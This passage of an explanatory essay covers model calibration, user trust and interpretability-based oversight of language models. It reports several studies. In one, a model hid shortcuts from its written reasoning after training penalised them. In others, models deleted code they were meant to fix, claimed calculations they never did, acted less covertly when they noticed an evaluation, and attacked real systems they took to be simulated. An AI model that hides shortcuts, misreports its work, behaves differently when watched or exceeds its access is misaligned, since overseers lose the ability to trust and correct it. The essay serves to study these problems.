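Model C is right 75% of the time when it gives 95% confidence, and 37.5% of the time when it gives 50%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.17.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how much the scores help with this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Model C is overconfident, but its scores are more useful than A's for choosing which answers to check.

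### What the model computes, writes and conveys

A model's confidence can mean three things. Its internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Its stated confidence is what it writes, such as "I am fairly sure". The third is how confident the model seems to the user from the whole reply, which can differ from both.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between the first and the last. They read the models' internal confidence from the probabilities of possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In one illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader gives it 0.95. These are the discrimination scores:

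| Model and type of question | Internal confidence | People's impression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers did not receive most of it. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

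Changing the wording helped more. The researchers had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer.

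A model's stated confidence can also be wrong, regardless of how people interpret it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones. These errors matter more when a model works as an agent because, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out, an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, check its work or ask for help.

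Even a model that was perfectly honest about its internal confidence would still make some errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that discrimination scores on realistic factual questions usually fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by declining doubtful questions meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. With a score of 0.85, the model still had to withhold about 28%. They recommend that models answer and express their doubt instead of declining. This gives the reader more information, but no warning about a false answer that the model would confidently repeat every time.

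### When a familiar name switches off the warning

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model," which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also describes part of the mechanism that determines whether the model answers a question. When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. It wrote "Pickleball" when given the same question as a sentence to complete, outside the assistant chat format.

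In the assistant format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated these "known" features during the question about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the "known" features during the question about Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

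The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't recall a correct answer. Once it had begun to answer, it gave a paper that someone in his field could plausibly have written. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

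People can also mistake familiarity for knowledge, but someone who half-remembers a paper will often hesitate. The model's reply about Karpathy gave no sign that the "known" signal was weak. The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to make large changes to the features to get these effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

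### Whether seeming human raises trust

A chatbot's manner can affect how human it seems without affecting how far people trust it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with versions of Gemini 2.0. The researchers instructed these versions to show different amounts of warmth and competence, or of two kinds of empathy. This table gives the change in average ratings, on a seven-point scale, between the lowest and highest levels:

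| Quality | How human it seemed | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.3 |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.5 | no significant change |
| Seeming to understand the user's state of mind | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust, and it didn't make the chatbot seem more human. The participants' average age was 21, and they all knew they were talking to an AI.

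Believing that a model has a mind doesn't seem to raise trust either. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to models, such as having intentions, and rated them more human-like. But they trusted the models' outputs less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7).

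In a second study with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, such as one saying both that divers can visit a sunken city and that diving there is banned. General trust is therefore separate from care with a particular answer, and users need that care more than they need general trust.

Neither study measured where people expected errors to occur, but Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment bears on this. Their human-like framing raised people's expectations of the AI, and it increased overuse even after they accounted for those higher expectations. It also made people more likely to assume that an AI good at one of the two kinds of problem was good at the other. A human manner may therefore do more harm by misleading people about which tasks to trust a model with than by raising their trust overall.

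### When resemblance would justify trust

Exams rely on the same assumption as the person who watched the model solve an integral. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. The same exam is valid for a model if every misunderstanding the model could have is one a person could also have.

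The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, often failed this condition. They correctly defined concepts such as a rhyme scheme 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they got about 40% of the tasks wrong when writing or editing an example, and about 28% wrong when judging whether an example fitted, where guessing would get 50% wrong. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Some students can also recite a definition they can't apply, so part of this gap may resemble human failure.

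Resemblance would justify trust only when the same tasks are hard for the model and for a person, for the same reasons, across the range of tasks the user has in mind. A similar average score or a similar result on one task isn't enough. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring their own progress, and that people's intuitions about how models generalise are therefore badly wrong. For example, someone who had seen Llama add correctly would not expect it to fail when a count of months runs into the next year.

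Even a real resemblance can make a model's errors harder to catch. On the logic problems, people and models both tended to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. A user can predict that error but is also likely to miss it when checking the model's work. Anthis and colleagues similarly argue that a person and an AI that know the same facts may do no better together than either would alone. A model that fails in different places from its user is harder to predict, but it can catch the user's mistakes, provided the user has some other way to learn where the model fails.

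## Oversight: reading a mind that may not use human concepts

Developers and auditors have to judge what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, so they look at more than its answers. They read the reasoning it writes, label its internal features and predict its behaviour from its apparent character. These methods describe the model in human terms, such as "plan", "lie" or "belief", and each works only to the extent that those terms fit the model.

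### Written steps and real ones

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also gave it problems that ask for five times some number, rounded down. They compared what the model wrote with its internal activity:

| The number to multiply by 5 | What the model wrote for it | What happened inside |
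|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | 0.8 | The model computed the square root |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A value, presented as the result of a calculation | No sign of a calculation |
| The cosine of 23,423, after the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer | 0.8 | The model worked backwards from the user's 4 |

The cosine of 23,423 is 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. The model chose 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 = 4. It then used the written 0.8 to reach 4, so the written steps were part of the computation, but their explanation of where 0.8 came from was false.

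A reader could catch this error with a calculator, but most long pieces of reasoning can't be checked that quickly. People also look for arguments that lead to a conclusion they have already been given, so the fault is familiar and a reader can at least guess when to be suspicious.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

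A model's written reasoning is better evidence of what it did when it mentions a shortcut than when it doesn't. TechSpot reports that researchers have caught models writing in their reasoning that they had deleted faulty code instead of fixing it. Such a statement is unlikely to be made up. When the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the reader can't tell whether the model took none or took one without mentioning it.

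### Distinctions with no human name

Even a model that tried to report everything might lack the words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. If *M* is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* is the set of those that people can interpret, what remains is

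*X* = *M* \ *H*

They call the members of *X* xeno-representations. A missing word isn't enough to put something in *X*. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can understand the difference without them. Unfamiliar combinations don't qualify either, since anyone can understand what a mermaid is.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might group them by a more exact property for which that phrase is only the nearest human label.

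Part of the argument is mathematical, with a property defined as any set of a network's internal states. A toy network with three on-off units has 2³ = 8 states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 properties. With infinitely many states, there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so every property has a description in principle, but it may be far too long to use.

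This shows very little about language models, because the same proof applies to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties have no meaning for the model, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people can't interpret.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that recur across many texts and change the model's behaviour in a repeatable way when researchers alter them, but that no label fits. An overseer could monitor or suppress such a structure without knowing what it means. So far, they offer only hypothetical examples.

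### Features that fit human labels

Researchers have found many features that match human concepts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes features that activate when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers activated these features in an AI assistant, it behaved the same way. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which are patterns of activity, also control recognisable character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the pattern for "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

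These experiments changed the model's behaviour as the labels predicted, which is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy. They don't show what share of a model's features have human labels, because most methods start from a human concept and search for it. Pierucci and colleagues think this is why interpretability researchers keep finding familiar ideas. Similarly, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it developed later.

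Much of what happens inside models remains unexplained, including for most of the texts Lindsey and colleagues tried. The unexplained part may contain distinctions that humans have no name for, or ordinary ones that their method blurs.

The strangest structures in the earlier cases, such as the circles that some models use in addition, represent ordinary numbers in unfamiliar ways. Slightly inaccurate labels seem to be a more common problem than concepts nobody can name. For example, the heads that Sahin and colleagues called mismatch detectors may instead signal that something is a separate record.

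### Teaching a model a new word

If existing words don't fit a model's concept, researchers can add a new word. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method for doing this. Researchers freeze the model and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word. They use the word in prompts such as "Give me a ~concept answer" and adjust its numbers until the model's replies resemble a set of examples. They then ask the model what the word means.

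In one test the examples were terse, single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and his colleagues asked the small open model Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". The suggestion worked, though it had looked like a failure at first. When they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than a few ingredients. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" even had some of this effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

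Putting the description back into a prompt tests whether it produces the same behaviour as the new word. This is stricter than judging whether the description sounds right. A similar test, if one were possible, would have ruled out Claude's account of carrying the 1. The test also shows that a familiar word can affect a model in a way no English speaker would expect.

However, the experiment doesn't show that Gemma has an untranslatable concept. People chose the examples, and a person can easily describe what the examples have in common. As with concept injection, the model was reporting on something the researchers had supplied. Researchers could study one of the model's own concepts by collecting texts that activate an unexplained feature and training a new word on them. Hewitt notes that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe such words.

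### How a model checks that bananas are yellow

Overseers usually assume that a model's knowledge is coherent, so that what it says in one context also guides it in others. In January 2026, press reports described an experiment that seemed to contradict this assumption. TechSpot wrote that a model treated "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" as fundamentally different kinds of problem, instead of checking both against a single picture of reality.

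In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red, as yes-or-no questions. They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

Instead, one group of attention heads responds when the two words match, and another when they don't. To find out why, the researchers split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

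score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ *k*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *q*ᵢ is the strength of a feature at the later word, such as "yellow", *k*ⱼ is the strength of a feature at the earlier word, "banana", and *w*ᵢⱼ is the head's response to that pair. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the matching heads' score and lowers the mismatching heads' score, while pairing it with "red" does the opposite. When the researchers weakened a feature for yellow and added one for red in the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

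The same heads help check sums. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers that are 5 apart matches the 5 in the question, and the model answers yes, apparently without adding the numbers first. Kamath and colleagues compare this to how a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the answer is far too big.

Checking a statement and producing an answer may therefore rely on separate mechanisms, as they sometimes do in people. The two could disagree, but Kamath and colleagues didn't show that they do, so TechSpot's suggestion that separate mechanisms explain why models contradict themselves goes beyond the experiment. An overseer still shouldn't assume that a signal for "this statement is correct" reveals what the model will rely on when it writes or acts.

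Models sometimes contradict themselves on simple facts. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct. It then began its reply by saying that it was incorrect, before reversing itself and apologising. Marks and colleagues attribute the initial error to the model's strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have expected the reply to begin by saying that the sum was correct.

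### Beliefs need more than a truth signal

Such contradictions make it hard to say what a model believes. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a proposal that an internal state counts as a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, works across subjects and guides what the model does. Researchers often look for such states with probes.

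A probe trained on true and false statements might instead detect what experts widely believe, or what sounds reasonable, because these properties can fit the same labels. An early probe for truth didn't generalise to negated sentences, though later work found signals that generalise better.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and act on this consistently, without believing it. Her acceptance depends on her role and the practical stakes, whereas a belief should hold across contexts and respond to evidence. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the situation and see what changes.

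In one incident, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises, but a misconfiguration let them reach real systems. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. If that belief explained the attacks on real systems, making it clearer that the systems were real should have stopped the attacks, but it didn't reliably do so. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone.

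By Friedman and Duede's distinction, "this is a simulation" looks more like an assumption that let the model continue than a belief that responded to evidence. It is also possible that the model would have attacked regardless of what it believed. Changing the conditions exposed the problem, which was not detectable from the sentence alone.

Friedman and Duede would therefore start with behaviour. They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability or trait being tested. In one study they cite, researchers asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more about such issues, both their stated views and their choices shifted. An overseer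 can use this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

Studying behaviour first can also tell researchers which internal mechanisms to look for. Friedman and Duede give the example of weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body, but watching them hunt showed that prey produce much more localised signals. Testing with localised signals led researchers to discover a filtering mechanism in the brain.

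Behavioural tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. A model that can track its overseer's beliefs, as Llama tracks Bob's, could choose its words and actions to keep the overseer mistaken about it.

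### Predicting the model as a character

An overseer can't test every situation, and a good account of the model's character would help predict its behavior in the untested ones. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose an account called the persona selection model. In their view, a model first learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its training text. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

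On this view, we can predict what a model will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This fits the surprising finding that models trained to write insecure code when the prompts hadn't asked for it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Models didn't do this if the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

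Here is how the inference would work with invented numbers. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious and a 99% chance that it is helpful:

| | Chance that a malicious Assistant writes insecure code | Chance that a helpful one does | Probability of malice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for it | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| The user asked for it | 90% | 90% | 1% |

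In the first row, the probability is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34%. Marks and colleagues think that treating all further training as this kind of inference is somewhat too strong but captures part of what happens. A study of GPT-4o supports their view, finding that the feature that most strongly controlled the model's harmful behaviour after such training also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

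If the view is right, overseers can expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They can use examples of human deception to find the features that matter when the Assistant deceives. They can also anticipate side effects of training. For example, teaching a model to deny knowing its confidential instructions might make it more willing to lie in general, so it is better to teach it to say that it can't reveal them.

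The view's prediction about written reasoning is less clear. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but training could turn it into a code that people can't read if the model treats it only as a tool for producing the answer.

### What the character might leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They compare several possibilities, including these:

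| View | Where goals come from | What someone who fully understood the Assistant could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Little about the model's goals |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | A drive that no single character has, such as keeping users engaged |
| Shoggoth, an alien creature behind a human mask | The network itself | Goals that may make no sense in human terms |

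Models trained as assistants show few signs of having goals outside conversations, which is some evidence against the shoggoth. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

Another result is harder to explain through the Assistant alone. In a prompt written from the user's side, a coin flip decides between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message with the result of the flip. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the model it was built from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the text even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues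 don't think such observations give much evidence for one view over another.

Models also make mistakes that no human character would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. They compare the contradictory answer about 3 + 5 to an actor following inconsistent stage directions. These explanations are plausible, but they make it harder to refute the view that the model is performing a human-like character, because almost any strange behaviour could be a poor performance. They also mean that an overseer can use this view to predict what the Assistant will try to do, but not where it will fail.

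The view may become less accurate as companies do more of the later training. Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to imitate, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the Assistant becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this training grew substantially. That is their impression from working with the models, and they think it could change.
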